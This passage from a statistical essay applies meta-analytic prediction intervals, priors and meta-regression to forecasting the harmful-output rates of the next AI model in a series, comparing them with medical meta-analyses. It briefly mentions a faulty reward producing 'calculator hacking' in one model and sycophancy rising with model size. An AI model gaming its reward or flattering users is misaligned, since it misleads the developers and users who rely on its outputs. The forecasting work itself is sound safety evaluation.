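p(θ_new | y) = ∫∫ N(θ_new; μ, τ²) p(μ, τ | y) dμ dτ

This is the predictive distribution. The integral becomes easier if we do it in two stages. For a fixed τ, the uncertainty about the average and the variation of the new model around it are independent, so their variances add:

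variance of θ_new, given τ = variance of μ, given τ, + τ²

The last step is to average these normal distributions over the posterior for τ. Röver does this with a grid of τ values. He computes the normal distribution for each value, weights it by the probability of that τ, and adds up the results. In one of his examples, 17 normal distributions were accurate enough for the average effect.

For hate, the result is again a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, centered on 2.98. Its scale is 0.609 × √(1 + 1/3), or 0.703, where the 1 stands for the new model's variation and the 1/3 for the uncertainty about the average. The 95% range runs from 1 to 407 per 100,000. Subtracting the sampling variance before estimating τ would lower the upper end to about 373.

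A range that wide excludes very little, so narrower ranges with lower probabilities are more informative. The same distribution gives an 80% chance of a rate between 5 and 74, and a 50% chance of a rate between 11 and 35. GPT-5.4's measured rate of 39.0 is inside the 80% range but outside the 50% range.

Larger samples from old models do not change τ, and the variance formula also implies that, for a given τ, the predictive standard deviation can never fall below τ. Even with unlimited conversations from three models, it would be τ × √(1 + 1/3), about 15 percent above τ. The table shows the effect of different kinds of extra data, assuming that the average and scatter of the log rates stay the same.

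| Record | GPT-5.1's true rate | Average across models | Next model's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, current samples | 30 to 46 | 4.4 to 90 | 1 to 407 |
| Three models, ten times the conversations | 35 to 41 | 4.4 to 90 | 1 to 407 |
| Twenty models, current sample sizes | 30 to 46 | 15 to 26 | 5 to 73 |
| Average and spread known exactly | 30 to 46 | 19.8 | 6 to 65 |

With ten times as many conversations, GPT-5.1's range would be less than half as wide, and the forecast would stay the same. But under the more careful method, which subtracts sampling variance, the forecast would widen slightly, with its upper end rising from 373 to about 403, because less of the observed scatter could be due to chance.

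More models would help a lot, since they would show how large τ is. But even if we knew the average and the spread exactly, the next model's rate could still be anywhere from 6 to 65. To forecast more precisely, a developer needs information about the new model or about why the earlier ones differed.

### The same distributions in medicine

Higgins and colleagues illustrate the contrast with 14 studies of "set shifting", the ability to move back and forth between tasks, in people with eating disorders. Each study compared patients with healthy people and reported a standardized difference, where a positive number means the patients did worse. The estimates ranged from −0.58 to 0.93.

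In the Bayesian analysis, the average difference had a median of 0.36, a 95% range from 0.18 to 0.55, and a 99.9% probability of being above zero. The true difference in a new study had the same median but a wider range, from −0.12 to 0.84, and a 95.0% probability of being above zero. So although patients almost certainly do worse on average, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true difference in a new study is zero or favors the patients.

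These studies were much less precise than OpenAI's samples, so shrinkage has a large effect. The study with the estimate of −0.58 had a standard error of 0.36. If we use the analysis's medians for τ² (0.023) and the average (0.36), the average gets 85 percent of the weight and the study's estimate moves to about +0.22. Given the other 13 studies, the negative result was probably mostly due to chance.

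Gaps like this between the average and a new study are common in medicine. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) examined 479 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews, that had a statistically significant average effect and some estimated variation between studies. In 72.4 percent, the 95% prediction interval included the possibility of no effect. In 20.3 percent, it included an effect as large as the estimated average but in the opposite direction. For example, a treatment that doubled the odds of recovery on average might halve them in the next setting.

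An AI developer that used the range for the average rate as its forecast for the next model would make a worse error as the record grew. With twenty models, it would announce a range of 15 to 26 when the next model's rate could easily be 5 or 70.

### Simulating the forecast

The predictive distribution rarely has a formula as simple as the one for our example, but simulation can always approximate it. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, set out the steps in an order that follows the two-level model. For the hate category they are:

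1. Draw a value of τ². In our example, this means dividing 0.741 (the sum of the squared deviations of the three log rates from their average) by a random draw from a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.
2. Draw μ from a normal distribution with mean 2.98 and variance τ²/3, using the τ² just drawn.
3. Draw θ_new from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and convert it to a rate.
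4. If the forecast concerns a count, multiply the rate by the planned number of replies, and draw the count from a Poisson distribution with that mean. (The Poisson distribution describes how many rare, independent events occur in a sample.)

One pass might produce a τ of 0.73 and then a μ of 3.2, which corresponds to 24.5 per 100,000. The new model's log rate might then be 2.7, or 14.9 per 100,000. At that rate we would expect 104 hateful replies in 700,000, and the final draw might be 97. After several thousand passes, the middle 95 percent of the simulated rates form the prediction interval.

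The middle 95 percent of the τ² draws correspond to values of τ between 0.32 and 3.8, so a typical difference between models could be a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 46. Passes with a very large τ produce the extreme rates at both ends of the forecast.

Noma and Schwarzer's own method differs in the first step because it uses no prior. They calculate Q, a measure of how much the studies' results differ relative to their sampling errors, and then the probability of a Q at least as large as the observed one under each possible τ². This probability rises from near zero to one as τ² grows, and it defines the distribution from which they draw τ². For the three hate rates, Q is 31.6. If τ were zero, a Q that large would occur about once in seven million samples, so the method would almost never draw a τ of zero.

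The last step matters when a developer compares the forecast with an early measurement. Suppose the new model's true rate is 20 per 100,000. A sample of 20,000 replies would contain four events on average, but the count would be between one and eight about 96 percent of the time, so a measured rate of 5 or 40 per 100,000 would be compatible with the true rate. With 700,000 replies, sampling would add a relative error of only about 8 percent, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the forecast.

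Once the new model has events of its own, the forecast becomes a prior. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) explains that analyzing all studies together gives the same estimate for any one study as using the predictive distribution from the others as a prior and then adding that study's own data. The forecast and the model-specific posterior are therefore two stages of one calculation. As with shrinkage, we can express the forecast's weight in events, and its scale of 0.703 corresponds to 1/0.703², or about two events. This is a rough guide because it ignores the heavy tails, but it suggests that a handful of hateful replies from the new model would outweigh the record of the three earlier models.

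### The chance of exceeding a limit

A developer may care less about a range than about the chance that the new model's rate will exceed some limit. In a simulation, this exceedance probability is the share of passes with a rate above the limit. For our t distribution we can also calculate it directly. A limit of 50 per 100,000 has a logarithm of 3.91, which is 0.93 above the center, or 1.32 times the scale of 0.703. With two degrees of freedom, the probability of a value more than t scale units above the center is

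½ − t / (2√(2 + t²))

For t = 1.32 this gives 16 percent.

A developer who treated the estimated average and spread as exact would use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.609 and get 6 percent. The table shows how much of the difference comes from each source of uncertainty.

| | Average and spread taken as exact | Allowing for an uncertain average | Allowing for an uncertain average and spread |
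|---|---|---|---|
| 95% range per 100,000 | 6 to 65 | 5 to 78 | 1 to 407 |
| Chance of a rate above 50 | 6.4% | 9.3% | 15.9% |
| Chance of a rate above 100 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| Chance of a rate above 200 | 0.007% | 0.05% | 4.1% |

The shortcut understates the risk more severely as the limit rises. The answers differ by a factor of 2.5 at a limit of 50 and by a factor of more than 500 at a limit of 200. Most of the gap comes from the uncertainty about τ, which is the part analysts most often leave out. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) reports simulations in which predictive distributions that ignore this uncertainty typically do not have correct coverage.

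The 16 percent is an average over many possible distributions of models. If the typical rate were 15 per 100,000 and τ were 0.4, only about one model in 760 would exceed 50. If the typical rate were 40 and τ were 1, about 41 percent would. The three hate rates are compatible with both distributions. Higgins and colleagues prefer to plot the whole cumulative curve, which gives the share of studies below each possible value, with a band showing how uncertain that share is. A developer could see from such a plot whether the 16 percent reflects a well-established distribution or, as it does here, a wide range of possible ones.

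Medical statisticians calculate the same kind of probability. In seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps, IntHout and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.51 on a standardized scale. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 1.60 to a worsening of 0.58. They used the corresponding t distribution to calculate a 14.7 percent chance that steroids would have no benefit or do harm in a new study.

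*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the share of comparable studies expected to pass a threshold that matters to patients. From 22 studies of exercise programs for people with heart failure, Siemens and colleagues calculated that 65.2 percent of comparable studies would show a worthwhile improvement of at least 5 points in a quality-of-life score, and only 2.6 percent a worsening of that size. The prediction interval alone, which ran from an improvement of about 20 points to a worsening of about 5, might suggest that the programs are a gamble.

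Siemens and colleagues set the degrees of freedom to the number of studies minus one, as we did. Higgins and colleagues subtract two, which would leave only one degree of freedom with our three models. The upper end of our 95% range would then rise from 407 to about 149,000 per 100,000, an impossible rate because it implies more hateful replies than total replies. The chance of exceeding 50 would change far less, from 16 to 21 percent. Exceedance probabilities for moderate limits are thus more stable than the ends of a 95% interval, which makes them more useful to report when the record is short.

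### What the normal distribution assumes

The two-level model uses the normal distribution for both the sampling error and the true log rates, and each use needs its own justification. The normal distribution describes sampling error well for counts like 36 or 76 but badly for counts near zero, where the observed log rate is erratic or undefined. Forecasters can avoid this problem by modeling the counts directly with a Poisson or binomial distribution, while keeping the normal distribution for the true log rates.

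The assumption that the true log rates are normally distributed is harder to defend. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, point out that the distribution of a future study's true effect is not testable. Differences between studies would tend toward a normal distribution if each were the sum of many small independent influences, but nobody knows whether they arise that way. They expect prediction intervals to be more sensitive to the assumption than any other result. The estimated average is much less sensitive. In their example of 40 studies on smoking and a marker of inflammation, it stayed at 0.29 when they replaced the normal distribution with either of two alternatives.

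For AI models, the assumption seems reasonable if a new model's rate reflects many small changes in training data and methods. It seems less reasonable if one change can dominate, such as a faulty reward that trains a model to behave badly. Calculator hacking, for instance, appeared suddenly with GPT-5.1, according to Williams and colleagues. Such jumps would give the distribution heavier tails than a normal curve.

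Suppose we knew the average and spread of the log hate rates exactly, and replaced the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The 95% range would still be 6 to 65. The chance of a rate above 50 would fall from 6.4 to 4.9 percent, because more of the probability lies near the center. But the chance of a rate above 100 would rise from 0.4 to 1.0 percent, and the chance of one above 200 would rise from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 350. Two forecasters could therefore publish the same 95% range even though their estimates of the chance of a rate above 200 differ by a factor of 40.

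Higgins and colleagues tried the same substitution on their 14 studies and re-estimated the spread. The interval for a new study widened only slightly, from (−0.12, 0.84) to (−0.16, 0.89), and the probability of a positive difference barely changed. Their conclusion held because it concerned values near the middle of the distribution. Forecasts of rare, extreme rates depend more on the distribution's shape, and three or four models are too few to tell which shape is right.

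Heavy tails also make the expected rate a poor summary. Our forecast for hate has a median of 19.8 per 100,000, but it gives about a 0.3 percent probability to rates above 100,000 per 100,000, which are impossible. Even if we capped those rates at 100,000, they alone would add more than 300 per 100,000 to the expected rate, many times the median. If a developer multiplied that expected rate by the number of replies to forecast total harm, the result would come almost entirely from implausibly large values of τ. Medians and exceedance probabilities are much less affected, but a sensible expected rate requires outside evidence about how large τ can be.

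## When the variation between models is poorly known

The forecast for hate depends heavily on τ, the between-model spread, and three models provide little information about it. Their log rates have a standard deviation of 0.61, which is compatible with a true spread anywhere from 0.32 to 3.8. If ten models had shown the same standard deviation, the range would still be 0.42 to 1.1. How a forecaster with a short record handles this uncertainty can change the upper end of the forecast by a factor of more than a thousand. The calculations from OpenAI's record in this section are ours.

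### The standard interval

Most software for meta-analysis offers some version of the prediction interval that Higgins and colleagues proposed, known as the Higgins–Thompson–Spiegelhalter interval:

estimated average ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

Here τ̂ is the estimated spread and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. The formula uses τ̂ as if it were the true spread, and the larger multiplier is meant to make up for the error in that estimate.

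Higgins and colleagues call k − 2 a compromise. Other statisticians had suggested k − 4, k − 2 or k − 1 for the related problem of estimating the average. Subtracting two is more cautious than subtracting one and still works with three studies. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, by Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), explains that the approximation is appropriate only when there are many studies and the spread between them is large.

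The table shows how far the interval for hate would extend on each side of the average if the standard deviation of the log rates stayed at 0.61 as the record grew.

| Number of models | Multiplier with k − 2 | Factor each way with k − 2 | Factor each way with k − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 7,600 | 21 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 19 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Average and spread known exactly | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

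With three models, the lower end of the k − 2 interval is about one hateful reply in 38 million, and the upper end is the impossible 149 percent of replies mentioned earlier. We could keep the upper end below 100 percent by working with the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate, but it would still be about 60 percent, which is uninformative because we already expect a chatbot's hate rate to be lower than that. A fourth model would help a lot, because the multiplier would fall from 12.7 to 4.3.

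### When the estimated spread is zero

The opposite problem occurs when the models in a record happen to have similar rates. The first three models gave unsafe help with self-harm at rates of 5.6, 5.5 and 5.0 per 100,000 replies, or about 11, 11 and 10 events at the listed sample sizes. Counts that small have a relative error of about 30 percent, so even three identical models would usually differ more than these did. Subtracting the expected sampling variance from the observed variance gives a negative estimate of the variance between models, which the usual estimators replace with zero.

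An estimate of zero spread between models is weak evidence that the models are alike. If the true spread were 0.43, three samples with about 11 events each would give an estimate of zero 28 percent of the time, and five samples would do so 14 percent of the time.

When τ̂ is zero, the only uncertainty left in the formula is the standard error of the average, so the interval can be too narrow. With three models, the multiplier is so large that the interval for self-harm still extends a factor of about 9 in each direction. With five models of 11 events each, the interval would extend a factor of only 1.5. If the true spread between models were 0.43, that interval would contain at most 68 percent of new models' rates.

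Noma and Schwarzer give the example of six trials of blood thinners for people with an irregular heartbeat, in which the drugs cut the odds of a stroke by about 63 percent on average. The estimate of τ was zero, but its confidence interval extended to 0.82. The standard prediction interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.24 to 0.59, while Noma and Schwarzer's method, which allows for uncertainty about τ, gave 0.20 to 0.77. The drugs look beneficial either way, but their benefit in a new setting is less certain than the standard interval suggests.

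Uncertainty about τ² matters more in another case. *Edgington's Method for Random-Effects Meta-Analysis Part II* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) reanalyzes seven trials of steroids for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The estimate of τ² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 2.13. When Kronthaler and Held treated the estimate as exact, the prediction interval for the odds ratio of death ran from 0.59 to 1.20, and the chance that steroids would have no benefit or do harm in a new trial was 9 percent. When they allowed for the uncertainty, the interval ran from 0.23 to 3.5 and the chance rose to 26 percent.

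### How the methods perform in simulations

Researchers set the true average and spread in simulated studies, so they can measure how often an interval fails. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (January 2026) tested every non-Bayesian method they could find in 3,024 scenarios. The scenarios combined nine numbers of studies (from 3 to 100), seven amounts of true variation, eight patterns of study size and six shapes for the distribution of true effects. For most methods, they simulated 5,000 meta-analyses per scenario. They calculated the share of true effects that each interval covered.

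The standard interval covered nearly 100 percent on average with three studies, then fell below 95 percent as studies were added. When real differences accounted for about a third of the variation in results, coverage was still two or three percentage points too low with 100 studies. When they accounted for about 70 percent, coverage was close to 95 percent with 15 studies. Versions that used the ordinary multiplier of 1.96 did much worse with few studies. Kronthaler and Held also found that the standard interval covers too much with three studies and too little with five or more, unless the real variation is large.

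Only the parametric bootstrap kept its coverage close to 95 percent on average in all conditions, even with three to five studies. Nagashima and colleagues developed it to avoid relying on a single estimate of τ. It simulates the forecast with thousands of values of τ² that are compatible with the observed scatter, as does Noma and Schwarzer's later method. In Noma and Schwarzer's own simulations, their method's coverage was equal to the bootstrap's or slightly higher, and its intervals were usually a little wider.

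### What a single interval can tell a developer

Intervals that cover 95 percent of the true effects on average can individually cover nearly all of them or far fewer. In one scenario with five studies and large real variation, about 60 percent of Mátrai and colleagues' bootstrap intervals covered more than 99 percent of the true effects. A few covered only 20 to 60 percent, and very few covered close to 95 percent.

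This happens because the width of an interval depends on how much the observed studies differ. When five studies happen to have unusually similar results, the interval is much too narrow. For coverage to average 95 percent, it has to be above 95 percent the rest of the time. Since coverage can't exceed 100 percent, each bad miss has to be balanced by many intervals that are wider than necessary.

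The method we used to calculate the interval from 1 to 407 for hate has the same property. If we ignore sampling error and assume that the true log rates are normally distributed, intervals calculated from three models cover exactly 95 percent of future models on average. However, about 70 percent of these intervals would cover more than 99 percent of future models, and about 4 percent would cover fewer than 60 percent.

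A developer about to release a model has only one interval, which is probably much wider than it needs to be but could be far too narrow. The developer cannot tell which without outside information about τ. A narrow interval from a short record deserves more suspicion than a wide one, because the failures come mostly from records whose models happened to look alike. For self-harm, the method we used for hate gives a range of 4.0 to 7.3 per 100,000. That narrow range depends on three rates that are closer together than chance would normally make them.

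A tolerance interval addresses this problem directly, because it is built to cover at least a chosen share of future cases with a chosen level of confidence. With three models, however, the interval is extremely wide. For hate, an interval that covers at least 95 percent of future models with 95 percent confidence would run from about 0.05 to more than 8,000 per 100,000.

Mátrai and colleagues advise against reporting a prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if real differences between the studies account for less than half of the variation in their results. But Nagashima and colleagues consider their bootstrap valid with three studies, and the handbook from Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, allows prediction intervals with five or more. A reviewer can follow the strict advice by listing only the individual results, but a developer still has to decide whether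 to release the model. At the pace of the GPT-5 series, releasing 15 models would take nearly three years, and by then the oldest might no longer be comparable with the newest. It makes more sense to look for other information about τ than to wait.

### Prior distributions for the spread

A Bayesian analysis can use a weakly informative prior for τ, which makes implausibly large values unlikely without ruling them out. Two common choices are the half-normal distribution, which is the right-hand half of a bell curve centered on zero, and the half-Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but a much heavier tail. Röver considers a scale of 0.5 reasonable for either one when the outcome is the logarithm of an odds ratio.

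With that scale, the half-normal prior puts half its probability on values of τ below 0.34 and 5 percent on values above 0.98. A τ of 0.98 means that 95 percent of models lie within a factor of about 7 of the middle. The half-Cauchy prior puts half its probability above 0.5 and 5 percent above 6.4, so it allows for much larger variation between models.

The table applies four priors to the three hate rates.

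| Prior for τ | 95% range per 100,000 replies | Chance of a rate above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on τ | 0.00006 to more than 100,000 | 26% |
| Flat on log τ (used for our earlier forecast) | 1 to 407 | 16% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 2 to 175 | 13% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 4 to 92 | 9% |

The flat prior on τ treats a spread between 10 and 11 as just as likely as one between 0 and 1, so it is less neutral than it sounds. According to Röver, the statistician Andrew Gelman generally recommends the flat prior, but when there are few studies he prefers the family of priors that includes the half-normal and the half-Cauchy.

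The choice of prior matters less when there are more data. Higgins and colleagues tried three priors on their 14 studies of people with eating disorders. With a flat prior on τ, the prediction interval for the difference in a new study ran from −0.12 to 0.84. With an inverse-gamma prior on τ², it ran from −0.008 to 0.73, and with a third prior, which depends on the studies' sampling errors, from −0.009 to 0.72. They considered these effects small, but the chance that a new study would find no difference or one in favor of the patients fell from 5.0 to 2.7 percent, a change that would matter to developers who care about rare outcomes.

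Analysts favor the inverse-gamma distribution because it simplifies the mathematics. *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, a study of medical research with continuous outcomes, provides inverse-gamma priors for this reason, but notes that another distribution fits the observed variances better.

The version that Higgins and colleagues tested, with both parameters set to 0.001, also has a problem near zero. It is almost flat on log τ until τ falls to around 0.03, then drops steeply below that. If the data are compatible with a spread of zero, as they are for self-harm, much of the posterior is concentrated just above 0.03, and the arbitrary choice of 0.001 has a large influence on the forecast.

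Our flat prior on log τ has no such cutoff, so for self-harm it would fail once we allowed for sampling error, putting all the probability on a spread of zero. We could use it for hate only because we ignored sampling error, which made a spread of zero impossible. The half-normal prior has neither problem. For self-harm, with sampling error included, it gives a range of about 2.4 to 12 per 100,000. It therefore narrows the very wide forecast for hate and widens the suspiciously narrow one for self-harm.

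### Learning from many past meta-analyses

A scale of 0.5 is a judgment, and someone else could defend 0.3 or 1. Medical statisticians can replace this judgment with evidence from thousands of earlier meta-analyses. Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014) analyzed 14,886 of them, covering 77,237 studies, in *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application*. Half of these meta-analyses contained three studies or fewer, so most would have been little use for estimating τ on their own.

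Turner and colleagues modeled all the spreads together and found that a log-normal distribution fitted the values of τ² better than an inverse-gamma or gamma distribution. The variation depended on what the studies measured, with a typical τ² of 0.02 for deaths from any cause and 0.16 for pain, which is harder to measure objectively. They published separate priors for 80 combinations of outcome and treatment, and a general prior with a median τ of about 0.28.

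They tested the priors on two meta-analyses of four trials each. The first compared drugs given after coronary stenting (inserting a small tube to keep a heart artery open). The usual estimate of τ² was 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0.005 to 30, and the matching prior lowered the estimate to 0.04. The second covered acupuncture for cocaine dependence. The usual estimate was zero, with an interval up to 4.12. The prior raised the estimate to 0.03 and widened the range for the average odds ratio from 0.78–1.55 to 0.71–1.94.

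In both examples the posterior for τ² closely resembled the prior, because four trials added little information. The method therefore depends on whether the past meta-analyses resemble the new one. Applying Turner and colleagues' general prior to the hate rates gives a range of about 4 to 100 per 100,000, close to the half-normal result. But there is reason to distrust the prior here, because it describes variation in odds ratios. An odds ratio compares two groups within the same trial, so differences between trials in how sick the patients were largely cancel out. A misbehavior rate has no comparison group, so every change in what users ask for affects it directly. The spread between AI models could easily be larger than the spread between trials.

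A prior for AI models should come from AI records, such as the rates of a developer's older model families or of its competitors' models. A few dozen such records, even with only three or four models each, would show how large τ usually is.

### Pooling the spread across kinds of misbehavior

OpenAI's record contains several estimates of τ, one for each category of misbehavior. Each category has its own average rate, but if the models vary by similar factors in every category, we can combine the categories to estimate a single τ.

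For each of the eight usable categories, we add up the squared deviations of the three log rates from their average. The eight sums total 2.91. Each category contributes two degrees of freedom, because only two of its three deviations are independent, so there are 16 in all. The pooled variance is 2.91/16, or 0.182, and its square root, the pooled spread, is 0.43.

With 16 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.12 instead of 4.30. The 95% interval therefore extends 1.04 each way on the log scale (2.12 × 0.43 × √(1 + 1/3)), a factor of 2.8, compared with 21 for hate alone. The table compares the ranges for the model after GPT-5.2, using the rates Williams and colleagues published for the first three models.

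| Category | Spread of the three log rates | 95% range from this category alone | 95% range with pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.26 | 19 to 248 | 24 to 195 |
| Harassment | 0.41 | 6.7 to 376 | 18 to 142 |
| Hate | 0.61 | 1.0 to 407 | 7.0 to 56 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 0.29 | 6.1 to 110 | 9.1 to 73 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 0.22 | 3.3 to 30 | 3.5 to 28 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.72 | 0.1 to 199 | 1.9 to 15 |
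| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.44 | 2.4 to 186 | 7.5 to 60 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 0.06 | 4.0 to 7.3 | 1.9 to 15 |

The pooled forecasts are narrow enough to be useful. Pooling lowers the forecast chance that the next model's hate rate exceeds 50 per 100,000 from 16 to about 4 percent, and the chance that it exceeds 100 from 7.4 to about 0.2 percent. GPT-5.4's measured rates fell inside all eight pooled ranges, although its self-harm rate of 3.7 was outside the range based on that category alone.

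This approach assumes that the variation between models is the same in every category. The observed spreads range from 0.06 to 0.72, but large differences are expected with only three models per category. According to Bartlett's test, a standard check for equal variances, differences this large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the true spreads were identical. But with so little data, the test would miss even quite large real differences, so it provides only weak support for the assumption.

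Pooling assumes that rates vary between models by a similar amount in every category. If that assumption is wrong, it could do the most harm for sexual content involving minors, where errors are most serious. That category had the largest observed spread, and pooling lowers the upper end of its forecast from 199 to 15 per 100,000. If its rates really do vary more than those in other categories, the pooled range is too narrow and gives false reassurance. For self-harm, the pooled range could instead be wider than necessary, because a developer that trains every model to the same strict standard may achieve unusually stable rates.

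The calculation also treats the categories as independent, but all eight spreads come from the same three models. If those models happened to be unusually similar overall, the spread in every category would understate τ. Counting fewer degrees of freedom is a simple way to allow for this. With 8 instead of 16, the factor would rise from 2.8 to 3.1, and with 4 it would rise to 3.9, which is still far below 21.

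Sampling error has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. It accounts for some of the scatter, especially in the rarer categories. Subtracting it, based on the listed sample sizes, would lower the pooled spread to about 0.37 and the factor to about 2.6. We did not subtract it because estimates based on those sizes probably overstate the sampling error.

Forecasters can compromise between estimating eight separate spreads and assuming a single common one. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) describes a model in which each meta-analysis has its own τ, drawn from a common distribution such as a half-normal, and the data determine the scale of that distribution. This applies the random-effects idea to the spreads instead of the rates. Each category's estimated spread then lies between the spread in its own data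 and the typical spread across categories.

We tried a simplified version on the eight categories. We used the differences between the observed variances to estimate how strongly to pull each variance toward a common value. The common value received a weight of about 3.6 degrees of freedom, compared with two for each category's own data. The range for hate became 5 to 74 per 100,000, somewhat wider than with full pooling, and the range for self-harm became 2.4 to 12. The weight of 3.6 is very uncertain because it comes from only eight variances and depends heavily on the very small variance for self-harm.

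## Adjusting for scale, training method and trend

The forecasts so far have treated the next model as another draw from the same distribution as its predecessors. But developers usually know more than that. They may have trained the new model with three times as much computing power or with a method new to them, and they know the order in which they released the earlier models. Any of these facts can undermine exchangeability, the judgment that there is no reason to expect one model's rate to be higher than another's. Statistical models can adjust for such facts, but with a short record the adjustment may lose more precision than it gains. We did the calculations in this section ourselves, using OpenAI's record and other published results.

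### Meta-regression

Meta-regression lets the average log rate depend on a covariate x, meaning a known feature of each model such as the amount of computation used in training:

θᵢ = α + βxᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, τᵣ²)

Here θᵢ is still the true log rate of model i, and β is the change in the log rate when x rises by one unit. The residual uᵢ is the part of the log rate that x does not explain, and τᵣ is the spread of the residuals. Only the residuals have to be exchangeable.

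If sampling errors are small, the variance of the forecast for a new model at x_new is

τᵣ² × [1 + 1/k + (x_new − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where k is the number of past models and x̄ is their average x. The first two terms are the same as in the forecast without a covariate. The last comes from uncertainty about the slope. It grows with the square of the distance between the new model and the average past model, and that distance tends to be large because developers keep building bigger models.

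In an invented example, five models were trained with 10^24, 10^24.5, 10^25, 10^25.5 and 10^26 operations. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations, the average x is 25 and the squared distances from it add up to 2.5. The next model uses 10^26.5 operations, about three times as many as the largest so far. Its x is 1.5 above the average, so the last term is 1.5²/2.5 = 0.9 and the bracket is 1 + 1/5 + 0.9 = 2.1. Estimating two coefficients from five models leaves three degrees of freedom, for which the 95% multiplier is 3.18. The interval therefore extends 3.18 × √2.1, or about 4.6, residual standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

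Without the covariate, there are four degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.78 and the bracket is 1.2, so the interval extends about 3.0 standard deviations. The regression gives a narrower interval only if adjusting for scale cuts the spread by more than about a third. If it cuts the spread from 0.45 to 0.30, both intervals extend a factor of about 4 each way.

| Training operations of the new model | 95% half-width in residual standard deviations | Factor each way if the residual spread is 0.30 |
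|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 10^26 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 10^26.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 10^27 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 10^28 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

A covariate unrelated to misbehavior would still narrow the interval by luck about 9 percent of the time. A forecaster who tried ten such covariates would have a 60 percent chance of finding at least one that seemed to help. She should therefore choose the covariate before looking at the rates.

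The forecast with the wider interval is sometimes the better one. If every tenfold increase in computation multiplied the misbehavior rate by 1.6, the plain average would match the rate of a model that used about 30 times less computation than the new one, so it would be too low by a factor of 2. One compromise is to use a prior centered on zero for the slope β. With a residual spread of 0.30 and a prior standard deviation of 0.2, the five models' data would get 53 percent of the weight, so the estimated slope would shrink by about half.

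With only three evenly spaced models, the regression has one degree of freedom, and the interval for the next step extends 23 residual standard deviations either side of the prediction, compared with 5 without the covariate. Williams and colleagues nevertheless used such regressions as one baseline for their GPT-5.4 forecasts. For each category, they fitted a line to the three earlier models, using the logarithm of each model's failure rate on difficult prompts as the covariate. They used the lines only for single-number forecasts.

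In four of the eight categories, the line came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the average of the three earlier models did. Its largest miss was for help with non-violent wrongdoing, where the earlier models had failed on 7.7 to 16.3 percent of the difficult prompts but GPT-5.4 failed on none. Extended to a failure rate of zero, the line predicted 0.7 events per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, about 16 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 13.2 would have been a much better forecast.

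### Does misbehavior follow a line in scale?

The formula allows for error in the slope, but it holds only if the line continues. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published findings on how particular risks change with model size and finds no common direction. In one family of models that interpret images, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent. Most of the comparisons covered two to five sizes, too few to test whether the trend is a straight line.

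Canale also proves that if the total effort needed to correct a model's faults is a sum of parts that each grow as a power of model size, a line fitted to small models underestimates the growth at large sizes. The same mathematics applies to misbehavior rates. Suppose one source produces 10 events per 100,000 replies in models of any size, and another produces 0.1 in the smallest model and ten times as many with each tenfold increase in size. The first three sizes have total rates of 10.1, 11 and 20. A straight line fitted to these rates on logarithmic scales predicts about 26 for the fourth size, but the true total is 110, because the second source, which added little in the two smallest models, now produces 100.

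Canale measured models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the computation needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as model size to the power 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. But the growth was steeper among the larger models, where the exponent approached 1.

On other measures, safety gains can slow or reverse as models grow. *SafeRBench* (2025), a test of models that reason before answering, found that safety generally improved with size at first, but that further scaling could reduce it as models became overly helpful. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that plan physical actions for robots. Among 18 open models, the share of workable plans rose with size, while safety awareness stayed between 38 and 57 percent and improved only 0.17 times as fast. The overall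 safety rate was close to the product of the two, so larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. That gain has to stop when nearly all plans work, and a line fitted to the rising safety rate would not predict this limit.

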